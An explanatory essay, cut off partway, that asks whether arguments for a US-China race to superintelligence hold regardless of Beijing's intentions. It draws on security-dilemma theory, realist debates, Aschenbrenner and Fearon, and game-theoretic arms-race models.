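# Whether AI race conclusions hold regardless of what China actually intends

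## What the dispute is about

Artificial intelligence (AI) is now a central area of competition between the United States and China. Many people who argue about AI policy assume that the two countries are racing to build far more powerful systems, or soon will have to, and draw conclusions from that about how fast to build and which risks to accept. Scholars and policy analysts disagree about how much those conclusions depend on what China's leaders want and what they think AI can become.

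Suppose an analyst tells an American official that Beijing is not trying to be the first to build superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people in nearly every field. The official believes the analyst and asks two advisers whether this should change anything. One says no, because China is a rival, its plans could change next year, and neither government knows enough about the other's intentions to risk its safety on a guess. The other says yes, because a programme designed to beat a competitor racing to superintelligence may be wasteful, or worse, if China is moving more slowly toward a different goal.

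The adviser who says no holds the structural view, that rivalry and uncertainty make an AI race likely whatever Chinese leaders believe or want. The adviser who says yes holds the specialist view, common among people who study China for a living, that accurate knowledge of Chinese aims changes which strategies are sensible. Holders of the specialist view disagree about what those aims are. One may think Beijing is indifferent to superintelligence and another that it is determined to compete for it, but both would tell the official to find out what Beijing wants before choosing a strategy.

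Published sources make claims similar to the analyst's. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, write that China "does not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence". According to Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races* (2026), limits on Chinese industry and Beijing's policy priorities have pushed Chinese developers to race for other kinds of AI progress. But Quaggin (2026), in *US lawmakers warn next revolution in AI race must be in America*, described a congressional hearing in June at which both parties backed keeping America's lead.

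### The security dilemma

The two advisers are arguing about what political scientists call a security dilemma, a problem much older than AI. Two states can end up arming against each other even though neither wants to attack, because the steps each takes to protect itself make the other less safe.

The term "security dilemma" comes from the early Cold War. Herz (1950), in *Idealist Internationalism and the Security Dilemma*, treated the stand-off between two nuclear-armed blocs as the extreme form of a problem people had faced throughout history. When groups live side by side with no authority above them, each has to worry that another will attack or dominate it, so each gathers power. That makes the others less secure, so they prepare for the worst, and their preparations give the first group new reason to worry. Herz called the result a "vicious circle" of security and power, and it can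 arise even if no group wants to attack or dominate another.

The English historian Herbert Butterfield came to a similar idea at almost the same time. In *The Tragic Element in Modern International Conflict*, Butterfield (1950) observed that people in the middle of a war see only the enemy's sins. Long afterwards, a historian often finds that each side was half right, one too wilful and the other too proud, and that a "terrible predicament" had set them at cross-purposes. Booth and Wheeler (2008), in *Rethinking the Security Dilemma*, show that Herz attributed the problem to the structure of a world without a common authority, while Butterfield attributed it to a failure of imagination. In Butterfield's view, leaders know that their own purposes are peaceful and cannot grasp that the other side is genuinely afraid of them.

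Butterfield and Herz also disagreed about whether understanding the trap helps anyone escape it, and the two advisers' dispute is similar. *To put oneself into the other fellow's place*, a study of Herz's thought, recounts that Butterfield saw no prospect of statesmen overcoming this mutual suspicion. Herz thought that leaders who understood the dilemma might at least soften it.

The standard modern treatment is *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (1978), by the American political scientist Robert Jervis, which gives the example of the British navy. Britain needed a fleet large enough to keep its shipping lanes open, but the same fleet could raid any coast, stop any country's trade and cut off its colonies, whatever British governments meant to do with it. When Germany started to build a powerful navy before the First World War, the British foreign secretary, Sir Edward Grey, complained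 to King Edward VII that a superior German fleet would let the German army conquer Britain, while no British naval victory could bring Britain any nearer to Berlin. Jervis thinks Grey was half right. Germany did build its navy for use against Britain, but the British tended to overlook that Britain could seize German colonies and trade in any quarrel, which the Germans knew well.

The example does not fully match the pure form of the idea, in which neither side intends harm, because the German fleet really did have Britain as its target. An early reviewer of Butterfield's 1951 book, in The Spectator's *Reviews of the Week*, raised a similar difficulty, and thought that Butterfield carried Christian charity "almost to excess" and forgot the power of bad men. If a rival does mean to attack, its neighbour faces an ordinary threat, so Booth and Wheeler use a separate term, "strategic challenge",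 for cases in which a government has concluded that the other state is a definite danger. The distinction matters in practice because, as Glaser (2024) notes in *Fear Factor*, the standard advice for dealing with a greedy state is to deter it, but an insecure state is harder to deal with, since measures meant to deter it may add to its fear.

Booth and Wheeler divide the dilemma into two levels. A government must first judge whether the other side is protecting itself or preparing to change things to its own advantage. It must then decide how to respond, including whether to signal that it will answer in kind or to offer reassurance. Misplaced suspicion can create hostility that neither side wanted, while misplaced trust can leave a state open to coercion. The analyst has offered the official an interpretation, and the advisers disagree over how far the response should depend on it. The dilemma's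 severity depends on circumstances, such as whether attacking is easier than defending.

### What would count as a race

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that does most cognitive work at least as well as skilled people. Superintelligence is far more capable than that. Rendall and colleagues suggest it might be as far ahead of humans as humans are of frogs or field mice. They also think the step from AGI to superintelligence could be short if AI systems take over the work of improving AI.

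From here on, "race" means a situation in which each side speeds up AI development, and accepts more risk, because it fears the other will get there first. Two countries that invest heavily in AI because it is profitable are competing, and some people may call that a race, but it doesn't meet this definition because neither is acting out of fear of the other. The fear is strong because one side could gain a decisive advantage, a lead large enough to let it dominate its rivals.

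Plenty of writing on the subject uses looser terms. *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), a collection from the research organisation RAND and the University of Pennsylvania, sets no single definition of AGI or of a race for its contributors. It also cites an article that counts five separate AI races between the United States and China. Someone who says that China is racing and someone who denies it may therefore both be right, if one means commercial AI and the other means superintelligence.

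### Intentions, beliefs and capabilities

The analyst's sentence was about intentions, meaning what a state's decision-makers plan to do. Intentions are easily confused with what those decision-makers believe about AI or what they can build, but each of the three can change while the other two stay the same.

A change in China's intentions could put the United States and its partners in more danger without starting a race to superintelligence. For example, Chinese leaders might think superintelligence is decades away, plan to spread existing AI through factories and hospitals, and have the computing power to train models somewhat behind the American ones. If they then decided to use present-day AI to prepare a blockade of Taiwan, the danger would increase, but their view of superintelligence and their computing power would be the same, and no race would have begun.

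China's leaders could also change their beliefs without changing their plan. Chinese scientists might persuade them that superintelligence could arrive within three years, but they might keep to the plan because they doubt that they can catch up and expect to copy whatever American companies build. An observer who counts chips and reads published plans would notice nothing, although the plan would now depend on a quite different judgement and could change quickly.

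A country's capabilities can also change while its aims and beliefs stay the same, sometimes because of another country's decision. Rendall and colleagues mention that the US government has allowed Nvidia, the leading American maker of AI chips, to ship its H200 chips to China under certain conditions. Such a decision can increase China's computing power.

The official then asks the analyst why Beijing is not trying to build superintelligence. Its leaders may not want it, may not think anyone can build it soon, or may want it but lack the chips. Any of these reasons would make the analyst's statement true today, but some could change sooner than others. One impressive demonstration might change the leaders' beliefs in a week, while a country that cannot buy enough chips may need years to build the factories to make them.

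American beliefs matter too. Jervis points out that decision-makers act on how vulnerable they feel, which can differ from how vulnerable they actually are. Karl Mueller applies this point to AGI in his chapter of the collection by Kreps and colleagues. In the same collection, James Fearon argues that AGI will not allow a reliable first strike against a well-prepared nuclear power. On Mueller's account, even if Fearon is right, a government that feared its rival was close to gaining that ability might attack to prevent it.

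### Four conclusions that share a name

People who talk about "the AI race" may be claiming that a race is under way, that one will come, that one would be dangerous, or that the United States ought to race. They often switch between these claims within a paragraph. The claims need different evidence, and China's intentions affect each one differently.

The claim that a race is under way is about the present. Rendall and colleagues doubt it, partly because they do not see the secrecy and technology controls that marked the nuclear arms race. The claim depends at least partly on what Chinese leaders think, because the definition above includes why each side is hurrying. If only one country were hurrying, out of fear of a rival that was doing something else, that would be worrying but would not yet meet the definition of a race.

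The structural view applies most naturally to the prediction that a race will come. Someone can accept everything the analyst reported and still expect Beijing to join in later. Rendall and colleagues themselves allow that China may feel compelled to race if the story of a race becomes widely accepted. Their forecast is more conditional than the structural one because it depends on what Chinese leaders come to think the Americans are doing.

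One can judge whether a race would be dangerous without knowing whether one exists. Rendall and colleagues name three dangers: a rival might overtake the country that started the race, the contest might set off a war, and humanity might lose control of the AI. The danger of losing control does not depend much on whose AI it is, but how bad it would be to come second depends a good deal on what the winner would do with its lead. People also disagree about whether speed is the main hazard. In the RAND collection, Sarah Kreps argues that the riskiest time is a long, murky period before AGI, when states misjudge one another, so a faster and more open race might be steadier. Miles Brundage replies, in effect, that speed makes companies and countries cut corners on safety.

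The claim that the United States ought to race is advice. For example, the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission (USCC) recommended first in its *2024 Report to Congress* that Congress fund a "Manhattan Project-like program dedicated to racing to and acquiring" AGI. Congress created the commission in 2000 to report each year on how economic relations with China affect national security. The commission recommended that Congress give the executive branch broad authority, and matching funding, to sign multiyear contracts with leading AI, cloud and data-centre companies. It also recommended that the secretary of defense give items in the AI supply chain a "DX rating", which puts an order at the front of a supplier's queue. All 12 commissioners voted to approve the report, and they placed this recommendation among the ten most important of its 32.

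The commission defines AGI more ambitiously than usual, as systems that are as good as or better than humans in all cognitive domains and "would surpass the sharpest human minds at every task". This is close to what other writers call superintelligence. The commission does not claim in its recommendation that Beijing has a similar programme, but it does say in the report's introduction that China is seeking global dominance in key sectors, including AI.

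The commission's emphasis has since shifted. A year later, its leading proposal was a new federal body for economic statecraft, according to The Tribune's *US-China Commission flags 10 urgent recommendations for US Congress* (2025). The November 2026 report focused on AI, chips and data security, according to Radio Free Asia's *美国会对华年度报告出炉* (2026), and two commissioners argued for tighter controls on chip exports in an entry the USCC posted in December. Building faster at home and slowing a rival down are different policies, and an argument for one does not automatically support the other.

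### Why a sound prediction can be poor advice

The structural view predicts that the United States and China will race whatever either of them wants. Even if that prediction is right about both governments, it does not establish that the United States should speed up, because other options, such as protecting its laboratories from theft or seeking an agreement, might leave it safer.

People with the same fear can also give opposite advice. Leopold Aschenbrenner, who wrote an influential series of essays on AI in 2024, worried about losing control of superintelligence and recommended that the United States compete fiercely, so that it could use part of its lead to work on safety. Rendall and colleagues share the worry but recommend that Washington avoid provoking a race at all. They differ from Aschenbrenner in what they expect a lead to achieve and how they expect China to respond to it.

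Jervis reprints part of a 1903 British memorandum that shows how advice of this kind can go wrong. In it, W. G. Nicholson considered whether Britain should build a railway to Seistan, near the border of Persia and Afghanistan, where Russia might also build one. He reasoned that if Britain alone built, it would gain a considerable defensive advantage at considerable cost. If Russia alone built, Russia would gain an offensive advantage. If both built, the advantages would cancel out, leaving Britain's position unchanged at considerable expense. He concluded that, on balance, Britain should build. Jervis notices that Nicholson left out the case in which neither country built, which Britain needed to weigh if Russia had no plans for a railway. Building might still have been the better choice with that case included, but nobody could tell from the memorandum.

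## The case that a race follows whatever Beijing believes

Someone defending Nicholson could say that he was right to leave out the case in which neither country built a railway. Britain could not be sure that Russia would hold back, and if Russia changed its mind later, Britain would have lost time that it could not recover. People who hold the structural view reason about AI in much the same way. They seldom write the argument out in full, but it goes roughly like this:

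1. No authority stands above states, so each has to look after its own safety.
2. No government can be certain what another intends, and intentions can change.
3. Advanced AI might give the country that builds it first a decisive advantage.
4. A country that comes second might never catch up.
5. Each government therefore has to prepare for the worst case, by building advanced AI as fast as it can.

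The claims about authority and intentions come from an established theory of international politics, while the claims about AI are newer and more disputed. None of the listed claims mentions what China's leaders think about AI.

### Mearsheimer's premises

The best-known version of the theory is offensive realism, which the University of Chicago political scientist John Mearsheimer set out in *The Tragedy of Great Power Politics* (2001). Realists explain what states do mainly by power and danger, and less by their ideals or forms of government. In "Can China Rise Peacefully?", the closing chapter he wrote for the 2014 edition, Mearsheimer restates his five assumptions: states are the main actors in world politics, with no authority above them; all of them have some ability to attack; they can never be certain of one another's intentions; they value survival above all else; and they are reasonably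 good at choosing strategies that help them survive.

This holds even if no state is aggressive, because, as in Herz's vicious circle, a well-armed neighbour might be hostile. Mearsheimer thinks the safest course for a great power is to be much stronger than everyone else, since a government under attack has nobody to call for help. He calls this the "9-1-1" problem, after the American emergency number.

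From this, Mearsheimer predicts that China will try to dominate Asia as the United States dominates the Western Hemisphere, if China's economy keeps growing. He also predicts that the United States will go to great lengths to stop it. His main evidence is American history. The United States spread across a continent, pushed the European powers out of its region, and then helped defeat four other countries that tried to dominate their own regions. He expects China to do something similar because it will face the same pressures. None of his five assumptions concerns communism or the character of any Chinese leader.

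Mearsheimer's prediction is about power in general and a future China roughly as strong as the United States. A government competing for power might still decide that superintelligence was a poor use of its money and buy submarines instead. His theory therefore implies an AI race only when combined with the claims about decisive advantage and coming second.

Mearsheimer's theory also depends on intentions more than people sometimes suppose. In a 2006 interview, *Conversations in International Relations*, Mearsheimer explained where he differed from Kenneth Waltz, the founder of structural realism. Waltz thought that the lack of a higher authority and the wish to survive were enough to make states compete. Mearsheimer disagreed, because states that want only to survive have no reason to fear each other unless they suspect that one of them might want more. He said that anyone who showed that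 states can communicate their intentions would deal his theory "a mortal blow". His claim is therefore that governments cannot know each other's intentions, especially future ones, well enough to rely on them. The analyst in the earlier example knows what Beijing wants today, but Mearsheimer would answer that nobody knows who will be running China in five or more years.

The interviewer then asked whether Mearsheimer's theory, which moves from uncertainty to preparing for the worst, justified invading Iraq in 2003, since nobody could be sure what a nuclear-armed Iraq might do in 10 or 15 years. Mearsheimer agreed that the future was uncertain, but he had opposed the war because he expected it to be a disaster and thought containing Iraq would be much better. He had weighed the harms and benefits of each option, since uncertainty alone did not settle which precaution to take. Likewise, fear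 of what China might do with AI does not by itself show that building faster is the right response.

### Glaser's reply

Charles Glaser accepts much of Mearsheimer's starting point but reaches a different conclusion. He is a defensive realist, which means he thinks states can often make themselves safe without trying to dominate anyone. In "Realists as Optimists" (winter 1994–95), Glaser argued that other realists had counted the risks of cooperation but neglected those of competition. If a state agrees to limit its weapons, its rival may cheat. But if it starts an arms race, it may lose, and even if it keeps up, it may make its rival more frightened and therefore more dangerous. When those dangers outweigh the danger of cheating, a selfish state with nobody to call for help should choose restraint.

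Rendall and colleagues advise against provoking China into an AI race, which fits this reasoning. Whether provocation is riskier than waiting depends on the circumstances, and Glaser does not think restraint is always right.

In a reply in the journal *Security Studies*, Mearsheimer objected that Glaser's theory is normative, meaning it tells states how they ought to behave and does not explain how they do. This is a serious objection for anyone predicting what governments will do, because they may race even when restraint would serve them better, but it matters less to the official, who wants to know what to do.

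### Jervis's two conditions

Glaser built on Robert Jervis's 1978 article, which identified two conditions that make the security dilemma severe. One is that attack has the advantage over defence, meaning it is easier to destroy the other side's army and take its land than to protect one's own. The other is that preparations for attack and defence look alike. Jervis described four possible worlds, depending on which of these conditions hold.

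| | Attack has the advantage | Defence has the advantage |
|---|---|---|
| **Preparations look alike** | Doubly dangerous: arms races are likely, and each side is tempted to strike first | The dilemma remains, but both sides may be able to feel secure |
| **Preparations look different** | No security dilemma, but aggression can still succeed; peaceful states get a warning | Doubly stable |

The balance between attack and defence affects how far an arms race goes. Suppose one country spends $100 million on forces that could attack its neighbour, and the neighbour can offset them for $50 million. If that response alarms the first country and it offsets it at the same rate, it spends $25 million, the neighbour spends $12.5 million, and so on, and the total never passes $200 million. If offsetting $100 million of attacking forces instead costs $150 million, each response is larger than the one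 before and the spending has no natural limit.

AI clearly seems to meet the condition that preparations look alike. Jervis's plainest example of a defensive weapon was a fort, which cannot occupy anyone else's territory. It is hard to think of an equivalent in AI, since a data centre that trains a model to schedule hospital appointments can also train one to find targets. In the collection by Kreps and colleagues, Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe argue that AI's civilian and military uses are so closely connected, and often so nearly identical, that checking compliance with an arms control agreement would mean looking into a country's military and economic secrets. Miles Brundage adds that outside observers probably cannot tell from visible signs alone what a country is using its computing power for, though special hardware might help. Vaynman and Volpe want leading states and companies to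 make military AI recognisable, for example by running it on separate hardware. If that worked, it would move AI toward the safer half of Jervis's table.

Whether AI favours attack is less clear. Fearon, a political scientist whose chapter in the same collection is mostly about nuclear weapons, guesses that AGI would favour defence in ordinary land warfare if both sides had it. Better sensors and targeting help both sides shoot, but attackers have to cross open ground while defenders can stay hidden. He also thinks AI-assisted hacking could make generals less confident that any complicated operation would work, which might discourage them from starting one.

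Fearon is less reassuring about a period when only one side has the technology. A country that could find every weakness in its rival's military computers, while protecting its own, might gain a large advantage for a time. Jervis's condition does not capture this very well, because it concerns whether a technology helps attackers or defenders in general. Machine guns can favour defence when both armies have them, but an army can still win easily if it is the only one that has them. The pressure to race comes mostly from the fear of such a gap, so governments could still be tempted to hurry even if AI favours defence in the long run.

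Showing that AI favours attack would not settle the matter either. In *The Offense Defense Balance and The Costs of Anarchy*, Trager (2024) uses a formal model of two states with no authority above them, and some historical examples, to argue that a larger advantage for attackers can lead to better outcomes under certain conditions, contrary to the usual assumption that it makes the world more dangerous. AI may not meet those conditions, but the possibility makes it risky to treat Jervis's table as a rule without exceptions.

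### Aschenbrenner and the decisive lead

The best-known case for an AI race is *Situational Awareness*, a 2024 essay series by Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher. In the chapter *The Free World Must Prevail*, he argues that superintelligence would be like having billions of automated scientists, each smarter than any human, who could make a century of military progress in less than a decade.

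Aschenbrenner uses the Gulf War of 1991 to show what a technological lead can do. Iraq had the world's fourth-largest army and plenty of time to dig in, but the American-led coalition was perhaps 20 or 30 years ahead in military technology. The coalition won the ground war in 100 hours and lost 292 people, while 20,000 to 50,000 Iraqis died. Aschenbrenner thinks a lead of one to three years in superintelligence could be as decisive. If AI systems rapidly improved themselves, he thinks even a few months might be enough.

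Aschenbrenner writes, "I genuinely do not know the intentions of the CCP" (the Chinese Communist Party), but he thinks the United States should assume it will face an all-out Chinese effort to build AGI. He says he would not count on the Chinese government being incompetent, or on it stifling AI because AI threatens the party. He also thinks an arms control treaty would be unstable, because each side would be very tempted to break it and very afraid that the other would.

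Much of this fits the structural view, but two parts of the argument depend on facts about China. Aschenbrenner expects an all-out effort once the Chinese Communist Party "wakes up to AGI", which he thinks will happen as AI companies earn more and AI starts to do the work of software engineers. This forecast that Chinese beliefs will change could be wrong. He also explains at length why a Chinese victory would be terrible, citing mass surveillance, the detention of a million Uyghurs and the crushing of a free Hong Kong. The structural argument does not depend on these facts, because the country in second place would be in danger whoever won.

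Events since 2024 have only partly followed Aschenbrenner's account. In *Aschenbrenner's Receipts*, Dubach finds his forecasts more convincing on computing and energy than on political coalitions, and notes that commercial deals and looser export controls do not match the security response he expected. A government with the fear Aschenbrenner describes would be unlikely to let its companies sell advanced chips to its main rival. Washington may not yet understand what is at stake, but in that case the American response depends on what American leaders believe about AI, and the Chinese response presumably depends on Chinese beliefs in the same way.

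### Fearon and the nuclear objection

Aschenbrenner says that the advantage from superintelligence would be decisive even against a country with nuclear weapons. He imagines better sensors that could find the quietest submarines, millions or billions of mouse-sized drones that could sabotage missiles on the ground, and robot factories that could build thousands of interceptors for each missile that got through. This claim matters because the winner could not safely invade the country that came second if that country could still destroy the winner's cities.

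Fearon doubts that AGI could take this protection away. To remove it, a country would need either a first strike that destroyed all of its rival's nuclear weapons or a nearly perfect defence against them. In a first strike, the attacker would have to find and hit submarines, missile trucks, aircraft and hidden stores at almost the same moment. Thousands of uncertain steps would all have to go right in an operation that nobody could rehearse, and the rival could make it harder by adding decoys. Even a perfect missile shield would not be enough, because a desperate country could smuggle small nuclear bombs across the border, as criminals already do with drugs.

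Fearon gives North Korea as an example. It has 7 percent of the US population and a tiny economy, but its nuclear weapons make it quite secure against invasion. The United States has a far larger arsenal but has not been able to stop the North Korean nuclear programme. Fearon concludes that even if AGI made one country enormously richer, that country would gain little power to conquer a nuclear-armed rival or coerce it over anything the rival considered vital.

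If Fearon is right, the claim that coming second is irreversible is also weaker. China and the United States both have nuclear weapons, so whichever fell behind would probably survive and have time to catch up. He accepts, though, that a country which believed its deterrent was weakening might respond with a costly and dangerous nuclear build-up. He also thinks that better targeting could help China disable American forces early in an attack on Taiwan, and that a country might seize land its opponent did not regard as vital.

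Aschenbrenner and Fearon are both guessing about technology that does not exist, and a cautious official might feel that even a small chance of a decisive advantage was too much to ignore. Fearon answers that if people may imagine any ability the laws of physics allow, they can invent endless threats that no policy protects against. The only rational response would then be to destroy all AI research everywhere. Racing would make little sense, because nobody could trust even their own government with such powers. His answer does not show that the chance of a decisive advantage is zero, but it does mean that someone who wants to race has to go beyond the "might" in the structural argument and say how likely that advantage is and why it would be safe in American hands.

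### Two races

In June 2025, a year after Aschenbrenner's essay, former Pentagon official Mark Beall presented a different version of the argument to a U.S. House committee. He said the United States was in two AI races with China. One was a familiar contest for commercial, military and political advantage. The other was a race to superintelligence, which he described as "humanity against time and our own creation" and said could not be won, "only survived".

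Beall recommended that the United States protect its technology from Chinese theft and military use, build and spread AI quickly, and prepare for the dangers of superintelligence. He wanted America to beat China commercially and militarily, but was open to a narrow dialogue with Beijing about superintelligence, and perhaps to a treaty if each side could verify that the other was complying. He and Aschenbrenner both fear what superintelligence could do in hostile hands, but Aschenbrenner thinks a treaty is close to hopeless and a healthy American lead is the main hope. Beall is more willing to try for a deal because he thinks superintelligence could be disastrous whoever builds it.

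The problem with Beall's plan is that the two races use much of the same equipment. The deregulation and faster construction he recommends for the commercial race would also give American companies more of the chips and electricity they need to build superintelligence. Chinese officials could not easily tell which race the Americans were trying to win, as Jervis's second condition suggests.

### Why build AI without believing in AGI

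Beall's commercial race suggests a more modest argument for the structural view, one that does not require anyone to believe in superintelligence. AI can make factories more productive and weapons more accurate. A government that thought AGI was a fantasy would still want these things and worry if its rival had more of them. It would buy chips, train engineers and build power stations, which would give it much of what it needed to pursue AGI if it changed its mind.

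There is already some evidence for the military part of this argument. *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* (Kempkey, Boddy and Ge-Wang, 2026) reports that AI tools tested in battle are already spreading and that China, Russia, Iran and North Korea are exchanging knowledge. It concludes that wars that do not pit great powers against each other are likely to speed up military competition in AI, because they show other governments what works. Whether this makes a great-power war more likely depends partly, according to the paper, on whether the new technology helps attackers or defenders. Fearon points to cheap drones, which helped Azerbaijan take Nagorno-Karabakh and helped Ukraine hold back Russia. An army that watched either war would have reason to want better AI, whatever it believed about superintelligence.

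This is probably the most secure part of the structural case, but it supports a weaker conclusion than its proponents usually draw. It gives China good reason to become a major AI power, but not to devote most of its computing power to ever larger models or accept a risk of losing control of them. A country that mainly wants productive factories and accurate missiles may prefer cheap, reliable systems. In the collection by Kreps and colleagues, Karl Mueller suggests that Beijing might choose to be a "fast follower", letting the Americans reach AGI first, copying or stealing what they learn, and trying to make better use of it. Under that strategy, China would be a formidable competitor and would spy on American laboratories, but it would not be racing to reach AGI first.

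### Do losers copy winners?

Some people think China would end up racing even if it started with a different plan. This argument came up on the Effective Altruism Forum, a website for discussing how to do the most good. In *Careless talk on US-China AI competition?* (2023), AI safety researcher Oliver Sourbut objected to a newsletter which said that "China" had smuggled chips, bought chips just under the legal limit and invested in its own chip industry. Sourbut asked who this "China" was, since various companies and other organisations had done these things for their own reasons. A reader, Stephen Clare, agreed that such language hid a lot of disagreement inside each country but thought Sourbut had underrated governments, which control exports and may have promised Chinese chip companies as much as $150 billion.

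One commenter thought that these details would not matter in the end, because a country that began with a poor strategy would see itself falling behind and, over time, copy whoever was winning, if only to lose by less. The separate decisions of companies and officials would therefore converge on the same strategy, which might include nationalizing AI laboratories. Waltz had similarly argued that states tend to imitate their most successful rivals because those that do not will suffer for it.

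The argument works only if both countries define winning the same way. If Beijing judges its progress by how many factories use AI, a more powerful American model doesn't mean China is losing by that measure. Beijing might even welcome the model, because Chinese companies could learn from it. Mueller's fast follower does copy the leader, but only its results, and leaves the leader to pay for the research behind them.

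Convergence is also hard to reconcile with the claim that coming second is irreversible. If the first country to build superintelligence gained a permanent lead, its rival would learn the winning strategy too late to copy it. The two claims are compatible if the rival learns earlier, from lesser successes, as Aschenbrenner expects when he says that AI revenue and automated programming will wake Beijing up. But a government with no interest in superintelligence would also want revenue and automated programming, so seeing American companies achieve them might persuade Chinese leaders either to race for AGI or just to sell more software.

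## When a rival's intentions matter in formal models

Defenders of the structural argument usually treat it as obvious that a government uncertain about a rival should prepare for the worst. Game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what someone else chooses, offers a way to check this. Anyone who builds a game-theoretic model has to list every combination of choices, including the one Nicholson left out of his memorandum, and say how good or bad each would be. In some models of an arms race, a government should race whatever its rival intends, while in others the answer depends on the rival's intentions. Changing a single number in a model can be enough to switch it from one kind to the other.

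### One number separates two games

Suppose the United States and China each choose, once and at the same time, between restraint and racing. The table shows how well the United States does in each case. The numbers are invented, and higher is better.

| | China restrains | China races |
|---|---|---|
| **United States restrains** | 4 | 0 |
| **United States races** | 3 | 2 |

The United States does best when both countries hold back. Racing alone would give it a lead but also expose it to the dangers of hurrying, so that outcome is worth only 3. A race between the two is worth 2, and holding back while China races is worth 0.

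American officials should hold back if they are sure China will, because 4 is better than 3, and race if they are sure China will race, because 2 is better than 0. They are never sure, so the choice depends on p, the probability that China restrains. On average, restraint is worth 4p and racing is worth 3p + 2(1 − p), or 2 + p. Restraint is therefore better when p is greater than two-thirds. An official who puts the chance at 75 percent should hold back (3 against 2.75), and one who puts it at 60 percent should race (2.4 against 2.6).

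In an assurance game, also called a stag hunt or trust dilemma, each side prefers restraint if it expects restraint from the other.

Now suppose that a lead in AI is so valuable that racing alone is worth 5 instead of 3. Racing is then worth 5p + 2(1 − p), or 2 + 3p, while restraint is still worth 4p. Racing is better at every value of p, because 4p exceeds 2 + 3p only if p is greater than 2, and no probability is greater than 1. If China has the same payoffs, the two countries are in a prisoner's dilemma. Each does best by racing whatever the other does, so both race and get 2, although each would get 4 if both held back.

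The official's two advisers could therefore agree about China and still give opposite advice. If racing alone is worth 5, the adviser who says no is right, at least when the countries choose only once, because the best American choice would stay the same even if the analyst's report about Beijing were accurate. If racing alone is worth 3, the same report could reverse that choice. The value of racing alone depends mostly on how useful a lead would be and how dangerous it is to hurry, so it has more to do with AI than with China.

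The zero in the table reflects a judgement about what China would do with its lead if the United States held back while China raced. If the United States expected Beijing to use the lead mostly to sell software, that outcome might be worth 1, and restraint would be the better choice once p passed one-half. If it expected conquest, the outcome might be worth −2, and p would have to exceed four-fifths. In the prisoner's dilemma, neither change would affect the best choice. Racing would remain best whatever China did, unless coming second to China were better than a race between the two.

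### A peaceful rival may still race

The probability that China acts with restraint, p, can differ from the probability that China is peaceful. A Chinese government with the same payoffs as the United States would also hold back only if it were more than two-thirds sure that the United States would too.

Suppose the analyst is 90 percent confident that Beijing would prefer joint restraint, but only 70 percent confident that a Beijing with that preference would trust Washington enough to act on it. If a Beijing with other preferences would certainly race, p is 0.9 × 0.7, or 0.63. That is just under two-thirds, so the official should race even though the rival is very probably peaceful. An official who took American good intentions for granted, as Butterfield believed leaders usually do, would skip the second estimate, put p at 0.9 and hold back.

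The official therefore has to know what Chinese leaders expect the United States to do, as well as what China wants. Those expectations depend partly on what the United States does.

### How a few committed racers can make everyone arm

The table assumes that each government knows how the other ranks the four outcomes. In *Arms Races and Negotiations* (2004), the economists Baliga and Sjöström worked out what happens when governments don't know each other's rankings. Their result is probably the best mathematical support for the structural view.

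In Baliga and Sjöström's model, two governments decide at the same time whether to build new weapons. Each knows its own cost of arming but not the other's. The cost covers money, moral reluctance and what the leader could otherwise do with the resources, such as reducing poverty. If neither government arms, both get zero. A government that arms bears its cost, and makes a small gain if the other stays unarmed. A government that stays unarmed while the other arms suffers a loss, which they assume is larger than the highest possible cost of arming. Either government would therefore arm if it were sure that the other would.

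Suppose governments' costs of arming are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the gain from arming alone is 0.05, and the loss from being caught unarmed is 1.2. Only the 5 percent of possible governments with a cost below 0.05 would arm against a rival certain to stay unarmed. The other 95 percent would most prefer that nobody armed.

A government with an arming cost of 0.10 is not a committed racer, but it has a 5 percent chance of facing one. If it stays unarmed, it has a 5 percent chance of losing 1.2, an average loss of 0.06. If it arms, it loses 0.10 but has a 95 percent chance of gaining 0.05, an average loss of 0.0525. The second loss is slightly smaller, so it arms, as does every government with a cost below about 0.11.

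But then the chance that a rival arms is about 11 percent, not 5 percent, and governments with costs up to about 0.17 have reason to arm as well. Repeating the calculation raises that chance to 25 percent, then 34, 44, 55, 69, 84 and finally 100 percent. A government can reason through all these steps before it decides whether to arm. The only stable outcome is that both sides arm, though very likely neither wanted to.

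No government in this example is irrational, and hardly any are aggressive, but the result depends on the numbers. With a loss of 0.9 instead of 1.2, the chain stops when a third of governments arm. That case is outside Baliga and Sjöström's assumptions, because governments with the highest costs would then never arm. Within their assumptions, the chain can stop if governments with low costs are rare enough. Suppose the same 5 percent are committed racers but nearly all the rest have costs above one-half. Fear of the 5 percent justifies arming only for governments with costs below about 0.11, and almost none of the rest have costs that low. Everyone else can hold back, although they would still arm if each expected the other to.

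The number of governments already close to arming therefore matters, as well as the number committed to it, and both depend partly on governments' aims. If Chinese leaders would much rather use their computing power in factories than on a race to superintelligence, their cost of racing is high in Baliga and Sjöström's sense, and they would join a race only if they were very afraid.

Baliga and Sjöström also point out that the chain cannot start if one side's preferences are common knowledge, meaning that both sides know them, both know that the other knows them, and so on. If it were common knowledge that China's cost was 0.5, a 5 percent chance of meeting a committed racer would not make China arm. The United States would know this, and would have no reason to arm unless it was a committed racer itself.

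This gives the specialist view only limited support. Suppose the American analyst discovers China's true cost and secretly reports it to the official. Beijing doesn't know about the report, so it still expects the United States to arm, and it arms too. The official can predict this and so has to arm as well. In this example, learning China's true aims changes the outcome only if China knows that the United States has learned them.

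### What talk can change

Governments can share such knowledge by talking. Baliga and Sjöström let each government send a message before it decides whether to arm. Sending a message has no direct consequences, and nobody enforces it. Every government wants its rival to stay unarmed and would say whatever makes that most likely, so the messages seem worthless at first. Baliga and Sjöström prove that under the most obvious arrangement, in which governments inclined to arm say so and the rest say they are peaceful, both sides would still end up arming.

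A stranger arrangement can work, in which governments with the lowest costs of arming (the "very tough") and those with the highest (the "normal") both say "Dove", while those in between (the "fairly tough") say "Hawk".

| Messages | What the governments do |
|---|---|
| Both say "Dove" | Normal governments stay unarmed; very tough ones arm |
| Both say "Hawk" | Neither arms |
| One says "Dove", the other "Hawk" | Both arm |

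Two governments that both say "Hawk" can end up at peace. Committed racers prefer to pass as doves, so a government that says "Hawk" shows that it is tough but not a committed racer. Two fairly tough governments can therefore recognise each other and hold back from racing. They care most about matching what the other side does, so they accept a higher chance of an arms race in return for knowing what the other side will do.

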